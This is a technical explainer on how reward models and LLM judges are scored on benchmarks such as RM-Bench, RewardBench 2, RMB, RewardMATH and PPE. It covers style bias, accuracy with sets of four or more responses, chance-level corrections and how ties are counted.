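The fit underestimates normal accuracy by three or four points. A likely reason is that the effect of style varies from prompt to prompt, which adds noise to the easy and hard comparisons but not to the normal ones. The fit is good enough to compare the two reward models.

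SOLAR beats Skywork by almost 23 points on hard accuracy but is less sensitive to substance. Its b is negative, so it tends to score plainer responses higher, and on hard comparisons the plainer response is always correct. The model predicts that swapping the two b values would give SOLAR a hard accuracy of about 38% and Skywork about 77%.

So hard accuracy needs to be read together with easy accuracy. Skywork scores 42.4 points higher on easy than on hard, while SOLAR scores 11.9 points higher on hard. A judge that ignored style would score the same on both, and its hard accuracy would measure substance alone.

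Of the 36 reward models in the paper's full results, the three with the highest hard accuracies all score higher on hard than on easy. SteerLM-70B has the fifth-highest hard accuracy, but its average accuracy is only 52.5%, the third-lowest.

The paper's comparison of DPO models with conventional reward models shows the same effect. On average accuracy, DPO models did better than conventional ones trained on the same data. On hard accuracy the result depends on the dataset:

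| Training data | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 53.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Conventional | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| Nectar | DPO | 86.7% | 64.3% | 25.4% |
| Nectar | Conventional | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% |

The DPO model is ahead on normal accuracy after training on either dataset, but on hard accuracy it is 20 points ahead after training on HH-RLHF and 20 points behind after training on Nectar. Most of this change in hard accuracy reflects a change in stylistic preference.

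### What the 46.6% stands for

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has a hard accuracy of 46.6% and an average accuracy of 70.1%. The paper's abstract gives the 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art reward models under style bias, but it is the score of this one model. A reader who took it for the model's average accuracy would conclude that the best reward model of 2024 performed below chance overall.

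The 46.6% is also an average over four domains, none of which has a score close to it. The Safety row below is the unweighted mean of that domain's two halves, which reproduces the published totals.

| Domain | Skywork: easy / normal / hard | SOLAR: easy / normal / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 / 80.0 / 33.9 | 72.9 / 82.7 / 80.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 / 65.9 / 28.4 | 44.5 / 52.3 / 60.0 |
| Code | 75.9 / 56.9 / 30.7 | 56.0 / 50.2 / 42.5 |
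| Safety | 97.7 / 96.1 / 93.4 | 56.7 / 85.2 / 94.9 |

Skywork's hard accuracy averages 31% outside Safety. Its total is near chance because it combines three domains where style usually outweighs correctness with Safety, where style has little effect.

SOLAR's lead also has more than one source. In Chat, it is good at finding the error, with a normal accuracy slightly above Skywork's. In mathematics, its normal accuracy is barely above 50%, so its 60.0% hard accuracy comes almost entirely from a preference for plainer answers. In code, it slightly prefers elaborate answers, and its hard accuracy drops to 42.5%.

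Low sensitivity to substance in mathematics and code isn't limited to these two. Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately and so should distinguish between them. Its correctness scores separated chosen from rejected responses only in Safety and overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

### Do the rewritten responses keep their content?

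Hard accuracy isolates the effect of style only if the three versions of a response have the same content. Liu and colleagues describe checking the original responses, but they mention no check of GPT-4o's rewrites.

Removing the Markdown seems to have changed some of the content too. In Safety, it cut the chosen responses from 385 tokens to 172, far more than the markup alone would account for. In one published example, about getting past a bank's security, the Markdown refusal includes advice to use strong passwords and two-factor authentication, which is missing from the plain-text refusal.

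Summarising can also remove part of an error. One coding task asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The detailed rejected response uses Python's built-in rounding function and wrongly claims that it rounds halves away from zero. The concise version keeps the faulty code but drops the false claim, so a judge has one fewer clue that the response is wrong.

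That problem could lower easy and normal accuracy but not hard accuracy, because none of the hard comparisons has a concise rejected response. Hard accuracy has the opposite weakness, because in two of its three cells the chosen response is a summary, which may have lost something useful. In Chat, a typical comparison in the top-right cell puts a correct answer of 40 tokens against one of 489 tokens that contains an error. A judge that picks the long answer may be responding to the extra information rather than the length. It is still wrong by RM-Bench's standard, which puts correctness first. But b, the apparent pull of style, may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, and only a manual check of the rewritten responses could show how much.

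RM-Bench also doesn't control for other stylistic preferences. Liu and colleagues found that one of their reward models strongly prefers code without any explanation. On code, its hard accuracy is 56.0% and its easy accuracy is 45.3%, although its average accuracy is close to chance.

### Running a generative judge on the matrix

Liu and colleagues tested no prompted generative judges, so their paper doesn't settle how to score one. A reward model scores the six responses to a prompt separately, and those six scores determine the nine comparisons. A generative judge that compares pairs must make nine separate comparisons, or 18 if it sees each pair in both orders.

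If the judge sees each pair once, in a random order, the guessers' scores in the table above still apply. If it must be right in both orders, the coin flip's score drops to 25%, as on JudgeBench, while the two style guessers still score either 0% or 100% on easy and hard.

Position bias can also hide a judge's bias toward style. For example, a judge might pick the first response in half the comparisons and the more elaborate one in the rest. If it sees each pair once, in random order, it scores 75% on easy comparisons and 25% on hard ones. A judge that always picked the more elaborate response would score 100% and 0%. The first judge looks less biased by style only because it ignores the responses half the time.

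Rating the responses one at a time avoids position bias and takes only six ratings per prompt, but it often produces ties, which RM-Bench would count as wrong. GPT-4o would be an awkward choice of judge in any case, since it wrote most of the responses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model built on GPT-4o could favour GPT-4o's style, but note that none of the reward models they tested was built on it.

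### Hard accuracy since 2024

Some newer reward models score far above 50%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces a series of models trained on a much larger collection of preference pairs, and the smaller ones have hard accuracies between 54.8% and 70.1%. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reproduces the full comparison, in which the best model in the series reaches 93.5%.

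Other recent reward models remain well below 50%. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. A conventional reward model bases its score on the last token of the text. Their alternative adds extra layers and combines the last token with an average over the tokens and a weighted average that can emphasise particular tokens.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Source |
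|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 40M pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, last token | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% | Miao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | Miao and colleagues |
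| Phi-3.5-mini, last token | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% | Miao and colleagues |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | Miao and colleagues |

Reward models built from Qwen3-8B appear in both papers, with hard accuracies of 70.1% in one and 34.8% to 43.6% in the other. Since the starting model is the same, the difference must come from training, and the obvious candidates are the amount and quality of the data. Easy accuracy barely differs, at 92% to 93% for most of these models, so it would not have revealed the gap.

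For Phi-3.5-mini, the new design raises average accuracy from 58.0% to 59.8% but lowers hard accuracy by almost 14 points. Fitting the substance-and-style model gives an explanation. s rises from 0.21 to 0.31 and b from 0.60 to 1.11, which means the reward model got better at judging content but also much more biased toward elaborate style. The rise in normal accuracy from 60.2% to 66.0% supports the claim that it got better at judging content.

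The same reward model can have different published scores, so comparisons across papers need some care. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B has a hard accuracy of 50.2% in Liu and colleagues' table and 56.9% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. A change in the data may partly explain the difference. The original paper's text gives 183 Chat prompts, and its Chat percentages correspond to whole numbers of comparisons only with that count, but its summary table and Wang and colleagues both list 129.

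### Reducing the pull of style

Much of the bias toward longer responses probably comes from the training data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and this mild imbalance led to a strong link between length and reward in reward models trained on such data.

In the substance-and-style model, a method that reduces b without changing s should lower easy accuracy, raise hard accuracy and keep normal accuracy the same. Two methods from 2026 come close to this pattern.

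In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) change a trained reward model without retraining it. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses that differ only in Markdown, and the researchers looked for features that were reliably more active on the Markdown version. They then set the ten strongest to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. This raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

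Wang and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's easy accuracy fell by 5.0 points, its normal accuracy fell by 0.8, and its hard accuracy rose by 9.2. Applying these changes to the accuracies that Liu and colleagues published reduces b from 0.66 to 0.42 and leaves s at 0.57. The reward model became less biased but no better at finding errors. Its average accuracy still rose by 1.2 points, because easy accuracy was so high that losing some of the help from style lowered it by less than hard accuracy rose.

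Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 preference pairs and estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's losses on easy, normal and hard comparisons. They used those estimates to calculate weights that should raise the easy loss and lower the hard loss, then retrained the model from scratch. For the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

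| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Averaged over five training runs, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and normal accuracy fell by 1.5. In the fitted model, b fell from 0.67 to 0.23 and s fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.40. So the reward model went from below 50% to above 50% on hard comparisons without getting better at judging substance.

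The effect of the reweighting differed greatly by domain. In Chat, it removed the bias almost completely, as easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. In code, nothing changed. On Safety's harmless prompts, easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. The reweighting had treated these pairs as examples of length bias and given them low or negative weights, although the longer response was rightly preferred. Restoring their normal weight reduced the drop in easy accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain in hard accuracy.

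The method uses RM-Bench to choose the weights, so RM-Bench can't be an independent test of the result. Sun and colleagues' main results are stronger evidence in this respect, since the features they suppressed came from separately written pairs. Wang and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench 2, where the reweighting lowered the score by 1.4 points, but they had looked at that benchmark too when choosing their settings.

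They also tried a cruder method, which set the weights using only the difference in length. In a single run, it scored 46.3% on easy, 66.7% on normal and 72.0% on hard, much like SOLAR's results. The 72.0% is the highest hard accuracy of any version they trained from Gemma 2 9B, but this model's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 74.0% to 64.6%.

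## What changes when the judge picks one response from four or more?

In JudgeBench and RM-Bench, a judge chooses between two responses. In most of RewardBench 2, it compares one correct response with three incorrect ones and gets credit only if it ranks the correct one above all three. Random guessing therefore scores 25% instead of 50%. A real judge with the same skill also scores lower, and correcting for the lower chance level doesn't fully remove the drop.

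### How RewardBench 2 builds its sets of four

Malik and colleagues published the benchmark at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, whose programme lists it under another name, *RewardEval*. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the incorrect responses | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
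| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | They break an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tested each response |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that a model should refuse | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | A manual check of the method, not of every item |
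| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct, so a separate rule applies | Manual check |

The details of each domain affect what a score means. In Precise Instruction Following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Malik and colleagues used a single model because it isn't clear whether a poor response that obeys the instruction is better than a good one that breaks it. Responses from one model are similar in general quality, so the correct choice depends on which response follows the instruction.

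In Safety, each prompt has one response that declines the request and three that comply. A judge that always favoured the most cautious response would therefore do very well there, which may help explain why the leading judges score around 90% or higher. RM-Bench checks for this habit by including harmless prompts, on which a judge that prefers refusals loses points.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Precise Instruction Following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt.

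Malik and colleagues chose four responses mainly to lower the chance level. They argue that this leaves more room for improvement and makes scores more robust in hard domains, where a judge might otherwise score close to chance.

### Representative scores

The table shows six of the leading judges that Malik and colleagues list, with all figures in percent. LMUnit, Gemini and Claude are generative judges, and the others are reward models.

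| Judge | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
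| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 62.8 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 73.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 35.0 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 72.5 |

Precise Instruction Following is the hardest domain for almost all of the judges. According to the paper's introduction, leading models score below 40% in this domain, but that figure is out of date, since the best judge in the paper's table scores 66.3%.

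Smaller generative judges can score close to chance. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists five with 7 or 8 billion parameters that score between 24.4% and 36.3% in this domain. The lowest-scoring, a version of RM-R1-7B, was right on about 39 of the 160 prompts, while random guessing among four responses would average 40. The judge scored 58.7% on Focus, so it can tell some responses apart, but apparently not by whether they follow an exact instruction.

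Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in the table, is still competitive. In *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, its developers claim the best results on seven reward-model benchmarks. The generative judge introduced in *Skill-RM* (2026) is built on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, but scores 82.9% on RewardBench 2, against 84.1% for the Skywork model. However, the general-purpose models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. The table doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or the other 2026 models that were right on about nine in ten JudgeBench pairs, so the Skywork model may no longer be the best judge available for this task.

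### From pairs to sets of four

In each set of four, the correct response forms a pair with each of the three incorrect ones. Let p be the judge's mean pairwise accuracy over these pairs, and b its best-of-four accuracy. A set counts as correct only if the judge picks the correct response in all three pairs, so every failed set contains one to three wrong pairs.

If the wrong pairs are concentrated, three to a failed set, the share of failed sets is 1 − p and b equals p. If they are spread out, one to a failed set, the share of failed sets is 3(1 − p). So

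1 − 3(1 − p) ≤ b ≤ p

A judge with 90% pairwise accuracy could score anywhere from 70% to 90% on sets of four, and one with 76% could score from 28% to 76%. These ranges apply to any judge whose choice among four agrees with its choices on pairs, as a reward model's does when there are no ties.

The three comparisons all involve the correct response's score, so they are not independent. If that score happens to be high, the correct response is likely to win all three. This means that the chance of winning all three can't be reliably calculated as p³, which is 44% for p = 76%. For example, a reward model that assigns random scores has a pairwise accuracy of 50%, which makes p³ 12.5%, but it picks the correct response 25% of the time.

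The same reasoning shows that the shortcut never overestimates b if the incorrect responses' scores are independent. Suppose the correct response gets score x, and F(x) is the probability that a single incorrect response scores lower. The correct response then beats all three incorrect ones with probability F(x)³, so p is the average of F(x) and b is the average of F(x)³. An average of cubed probabilities is never smaller than the cube of their average, so b is at least p³.

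Getting a single prediction requires an assumption about how the scores vary. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, has a standard one for experiments in which a person must say, for example, which of m intervals contained a faint tone. Applied to judges, it treats the incorrect responses' scores as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct response's score comes from the same distribution shifted up by d, and all the draws are independent. Then

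pairwise accuracy = Φ(d/√2)

accuracy with m responses = ∫ φ(x − d) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is defined as in the substance-and-style model. For each possible score x of the correct response, the integral multiplies the probability density of x by the probability that all m − 1 incorrect responses score lower, then sums these products. When d = 0, the result is 1/m, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

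Take a judge with d = 1, which has a pairwise accuracy of 76%:

| Responses per item | Chance level | Predicted accuracy | If comparisons were independent | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 63.4% | 57.8% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 25% | 55.2% | 43.9% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 0.27 |

This judge is equally good in every row, yet its chance-corrected score falls from 0.52 to 0.27. The correction assumes that a judge either can identify the correct response or guesses. A judge that could identify it on 52% of items and guessed on the rest would score 64% on sets of four. The judge in the table scores only 55%, because its scores are noisy on every item and each extra incorrect response could outscore the correct one. Chance-corrected scores from pairs and from sets of four are therefore not on the same scale.

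The formula also qualifies the argument that four responses keep scores in hard domains further from guessing:

| d | Pairwise accuracy | Points above chance | Best-of-four accuracy | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 13.8 | 39.3% | 14.3 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 26.0 | 55.2% | 30.2 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 42.1 | 82.3% | 57.3 |

With four responses instead of two, a strong judge scores further above chance, but a weak one hardly gains anything because its score falls almost as much as the chance level. Under this model, Claude Opus 4's low score of 41.9% on Precise Instruction Following corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 66%, which is weak but well above guessing.

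### A check on real reward models

The *RMB* benchmark (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests the same judges on both pairs and longer lists. The responses come from 14 language models, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5. Each of the 3,786 lists has a winner and at least two losers with lower ratings. The lists are meant to match how best-of-N sampling uses a reward model.

The lists vary in length, so there is no single chance level. A list counts as correct if the judge prefers the winner to every loser. If g is 1 when the judge prefers the winner to a given loser and 0 otherwise, the credit for a list with k losers is the product

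g(winner, loser₁) × … × g(winner, loserₖ)

The last two columns below show the results of applying the signal-detection formula to the published pairwise accuracies on helpfulness, for lists of three and four responses, respectively.

| Reward model | Pairs | Lists | Predicted, three responses | Predicted, four responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | 81.8% | 67.9% | 71.2% | 64.0% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% | 65.2% | 57.2% |
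| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 65.3% | 47.2% | 50.0% | 41.1% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13b-preference-mix-rm | 56.2% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 31.0% |

All four list scores fall between the two predictions, as do the scores of the other reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested. The know-or-guess assumption fits much less well than the signal-detection formula. It would match the list scores only if the lists had about four responses for the weakest reward model and more than eight for Eurus, but both judged the same lists. The evidence is rough because the pairs and the lists are separate sets and may differ in difficulty, but it favours the signal-detection formula for converting between formats.

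Generative judges in *RMB* compare each pair of responses separately, so their verdicts may not form a consistent ranking. This makes their chance level lower than that of reward models. With two losers in a list, a judge that flips a coin for each comparison prefers the winner to both losers 25% of the time, while a reward model with random scores does so 33.3% of the time. With three losers, the figures are 12.5% and 25%.

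Two judges can rank differently on lists than on pairs. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 66.1% of pairs but only 29.9% of lists, while the Tulu reward model was right on fewer pairs (54.5%) but more lists (35.1%). Zhou and colleagues found that generative judges generally lost more accuracy than reward models going from pairs to lists. They also found that some generative judges gave neutral answers about harmful material, so inconsistent verdicts may explain only part of the drop.

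Zhou and colleagues' finding that generative critics do better on lists than on pairs looks doubtful. These critics are models trained to comment on a pair of responses and name the better one. For harmlessness, the paper's table gives each of the two critics tested the same score in both formats, 61.4% for one and 57.8% for the other. If both formats used the same material, a critic that failed a list would also have to get every pairing of the best response with a losing one wrong, so a copying error seems more likely.

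The labels are also less certain than in RewardBench 2. In a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's ratings on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. Label errors matter more in longer lists, because a good judge can fail the whole list if just one response labeled a loser is actually better than the winner.

### Two ways to ask a generative judge

Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for generative judges. With the first, the judge sees all four responses and picks the best. With the second, it sees one response at a time and rates each from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated response counts as its choice. If several responses tie for the top rating, the judge gets partial credit.

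Both methods have a chance level of 25%, but position bias can affect the first and ties can affect the second. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long responses, also tests generative judges with both methods.

Malik and colleagues try two prompts on each generative judge and report the better result, because researchers haven't settled how best to prompt one. This gives generative judges two attempts, while reward models get one. If the two prompts were equally good, picking the higher average would probably add less than a point by luck. A developer who tries only one prompt has a bigger problem, since it may be the wrong one for that judge.

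The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a judge's accuracy, even when it compares only two responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three generative judges with two prompts, labelled ArenaHard and Alpaca. Claude 3.5 averaged 68% with the ArenaHard prompt and 59% with the Alpaca prompt. On mathematics alone, its accuracy was 86% with one prompt and 63% with the other.

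RewardBench 2 contains an accidental test of the same kind for sets of four. To check the Factuality labels, Malik and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the four responses and asked which was the most accurate. They discarded the roughly 30% of items where its choice disagreed with GPT-4o's label, so Claude must have picked the correct response on every item that remained. Yet it scored only 73.3% on Factuality when they tested it as a judge.

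The 27-point drop could have several causes. The judging prompt asks for the best response, not the most accurate one, and Claude's published score may come from separate ratings. The order of the responses may have changed, and Claude may give different answers to the same prompt. Whatever the cause, a verdict on four responses can depend heavily on how the researchers ask for it.

Position bias among four responses is hard to separate from these other effects. Malik and colleagues don't report how often a judge changes its choice when the four responses are reordered. But the same bias lowers accuracy more with four responses than with two. Suppose a judge picks the first response on a fifth of all items regardless of content, and is right on 80% of the others. If the correct response is equally likely to be in any position, the judge scores 74% on pairs and 69% on sets of four, compared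 with 80% on both without the bias.

A direct test would show each set four times, so that every response appears once in every position. Averaging the four results would keep the chance level at 25%. If the judge had to be right all four times, as in JudgeBench's both-order rule, a judge that guessed again each time would score 0.4%, while one that guessed once and kept picking the same response would still score 25%.

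Showing a judge all four responses together also creates a shortcut that isn't available with pairs. In one published Math example, the correct response calls a triangle acute and the three incorrect ones call it obtuse. In Safety, one response declines and three comply. A judge could get both right by picking the odd one out, without knowing geometry or recognising danger. A judge that picked the answer most responses share would get both wrong. There is no evidence that leading judges use either strategy, and a reward model can't, because it scores each response separately.

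### One correct solution among nine wrong ones

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) present RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. Each problem has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so the chance level is 10%. They used nine incorrect solutions because beating one particular wrong solution is weak evidence of how a reward model handles others.

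Because this is strict, they also report the mean reciprocal rank. The correct solution earns 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. A random ranking averages

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 ≈ 0.29

so a mean reciprocal rank of 0.29 and an accuracy of 10% are the same level of performance.

The 2024 paper *AceMath* compares reward models' accuracy on RewardMATH with their accuracy on the mathematics pairs in the first RewardBench. Accuracy on the pairs can exceed 95%, while most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, which has ten solutions per problem. Much of this difference comes from the number of solutions. In the signal-detection model, 30% accuracy with ten solutions corresponds to about 73% on pairs, so the comparable fall is from 95% to about 73%.

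The remaining fall probably has to do with style. In the first RewardBench, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one, and the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model could learn to pick the human style. In RewardMATH, GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution, so it looks more like the incorrect ones.

Most generative judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero on RewardMATH, well below the 10% expected from random scores. Kim and colleagues had the judges rate each solution separately, and most gave the correct and incorrect solutions the same rating. A judge gets credit only if it rates the correct solution above all the others, so ties lowered the scores even when the judge didn't prefer a wrong solution.

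### When several responses may be correct

Sets with exactly one correct response are easy to score, but a language model may produce any number of correct responses when it answers the same question many times. Frick and colleagues kept this variation in the correctness part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They sampled questions from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, and had four language models answer each question 32 times. An automatic check marked every response as correct or incorrect.

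They discarded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since the judge's choice could not change the result. With a few exceptions, they also dropped questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses. That left 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each.

The main score is a best-of-K curve. For each K from 1 to 32, it shows the probability that the reward model gives its highest reward to a correct response among K randomly drawn responses.

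If a share c of the responses to a prompt is correct, a random choice among K of them is correct with probability c for any K, rather than 1/K. Averaged over the prompts, chance accuracy therefore equals the generator's accuracy. Every reward model's curve of accuracy against K starts at that value, because at K = 1 there is only one response to pick.

The best possible score changes with K too. Suppose 8 of the 32 responses are correct, so c is 25%. With K = 4, there is at least one correct response in the draw only 70.4% of the time, so even a perfect judge can't score higher. A fair correction has to use both limits:

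corrected score = (score − c) / (best possible score − c)

A judge that scored 50% on this prompt would get 0.55 after correction for chance. The usual formula, which assumes that a perfect judge scores 100%, would give it 0.33.

Frick and colleagues summarize each curve with three numbers. The first two are its highest point and its value at K = 32. If the value at K = 32 is below the highest point, the reward model becomes less accurate with more responses to choose from, because a larger draw is more likely to include a wrong response that it scores too highly. The third number is the average squared difference between the correctness of the chosen response and that of the best one available. Since correctness is either 0 or 1, this equals the share of draws in which a correct response was available but the reward model did not choose it.

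PPE also reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single prompt, this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties worth half, so the chance level is 50%. Frick and colleagues first rescale the rewards for each prompt to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling would not change the area for a single prompt, so they appear to pool responses from different prompts. With pooling, a reward model could rank the responses to every prompt perfectly and still score below 100%, because a correct response to one prompt might have a lower rescaled reward than an incorrect response to another.

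Asking a generative judge to compare 32 responses at once is impractical, so PPE also has a pairwise test. Frick and colleagues drew five pairs of responses for each prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response in random order. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69%, just ahead of Claude 3.5's 68%. On the coding test, several reward models scored near or below the 50% chance level.

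NaiveVerbosityModel, an entry that seems to rank responses by length alone, scored between 48% and 52% on four of PPE's five tests but 31% on coding, where the longer program was usually the wrong one. This shows that 50% isn't the right reference point for every bias. A reward model that favoured length would do badly on coding, but the other four tests would show little sign of the bias.

When several responses may be correct, a simple method that uses no reward model can also be a better reference point than random choice. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers reward models that score each step of a solution. In one experiment, a language model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of questions, mostly on mathematics. At least one of the eight was correct for 77.5% of problems on average, so no selection method could score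 higher than that. Choosing the most common final answer, without a reward model, scored 70.2%.

Three existing step-by-step reward models, each with three ways of combining the step scores, selected correct solutions for between 66.6% and 69.4% of problems. All of these results are below what a developer could get by picking the most common answer, though they are well above the 12.5% that a guesser would get if exactly one solution in eight were correct.

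## How are equal scores and several correct answers counted?

Benchmarks differ in how they count equal scores. A scorer that rates every answer the same gets 0% on RM-Bench but 25% on most of RewardBench 2. In RewardBench 2's Ties domain, a good judge should score several correct answers about equally. Guessing scores very low there, so the chance level for the whole benchmark is below 25%.

### What a tie is worth

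RM-Bench counts ties as wrong, but Malik and colleagues give partial credit when a generative judge rates responses one at a time. The judge earns 0.5 if the correct response ties for the top rating with one other response, 0.33 if it ties with two, and 0.25 if it ties with three.

The table applies three rules to the same ratings, with the correct response listed first.

| Ratings | Partial credit | Ties count as wrong | First of the highest ratings wins |
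|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 6, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 8, 6, 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 6, 8, 8, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the result of an easy programming mistake. Functions that find the largest number in a list usually return the first one when several are equal. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) points out that RewardBench 2's data always lists the correct response first. A program that breaks ties this way would therefore give the constant scorer 100%.

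Ties can cause a similar problem with pairs. If a program picks response A when A scores higher and response B otherwise, it picks B in every tie. This could affect reward models on JudgeBench, because the benchmark's published rule for ties covers only judges that see each pair twice. A model that gives every response the same score would get 0% if ties counted as wrong, but about 50% if the program picked B in every tie and B was correct half the time.

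Partial credit equals the average score a judge would get by breaking its ties at random. The chance level therefore stays at 25% for any judge whose ratings have nothing to do with correctness, even if it uses only one or two different ratings. If ties count as wrong, the chance level depends on how many ratings the judge uses. Suppose it gives each response one of r ratings at random, all equally likely. The correct response gets the j-th lowest rating with probability 1/r, and each of the other three gets a lower one with probability (j − 1)/r. Adding up the possibilities gives

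chance level when ties count as wrong = (0³ + 1³ + … + (r − 1)³) / r⁴

| Ratings in use | Two responses, ties wrong | Four responses, ties wrong | Four responses, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 16% | 25% |
| 10 | 45% | 20.3% | 25% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 24.5% | 25% |

A judge with a ten-point scale that only gives 8s and 9s belongs in the second row, not the fourth. Adding a tiny random number to each rating would raise its expected score to the partial-credit level without improving its judgments. The strict rule therefore partly measures whether a judge avoids ties.

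Partial credit makes sense when a developer always needs one response and would pick at random among the top-rated ones. If the developer treats a tie as a failure, for example because a person then has to step in, the strict rule fits better.

A Stanford collection of item-level results covers 188 systems on Malik and colleagues' benchmark, and about 2% of its entries are fractions. Ties are more common than that, because a tie for first place among wrong responses scores 0 and can't be distinguished in the data from any other wrong answer.

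### Averaging repeated ratings

Ties are far more frequent for some generative judges. Lail and Markham had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate each response once from 1 to 10, using RewardBench 2's prompt, and it tied on 20.4% of the items. They then took eight ratings of each response and compared the averages. An average of eight whole numbers moves in steps of one eighth, so it can take 73 values from 1 to 10 instead of ten. The method needs some randomness in the judge's output, since eight identical ratings would average to the same number.

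| GPT-5.4's ratings | Accuracy, ties wrong | Items tied |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 71.7% | 20.4% |
| One rating, with a criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% |
| Average of eight | 81.5% | 4.5% |
| Average of eight, with a criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% |

The criterion is one extra sentence given to the judge about what matters in that domain, such as valid reasoning in Math. Adding it takes almost no effort, but a developer has to know what kind of question the judge is given.

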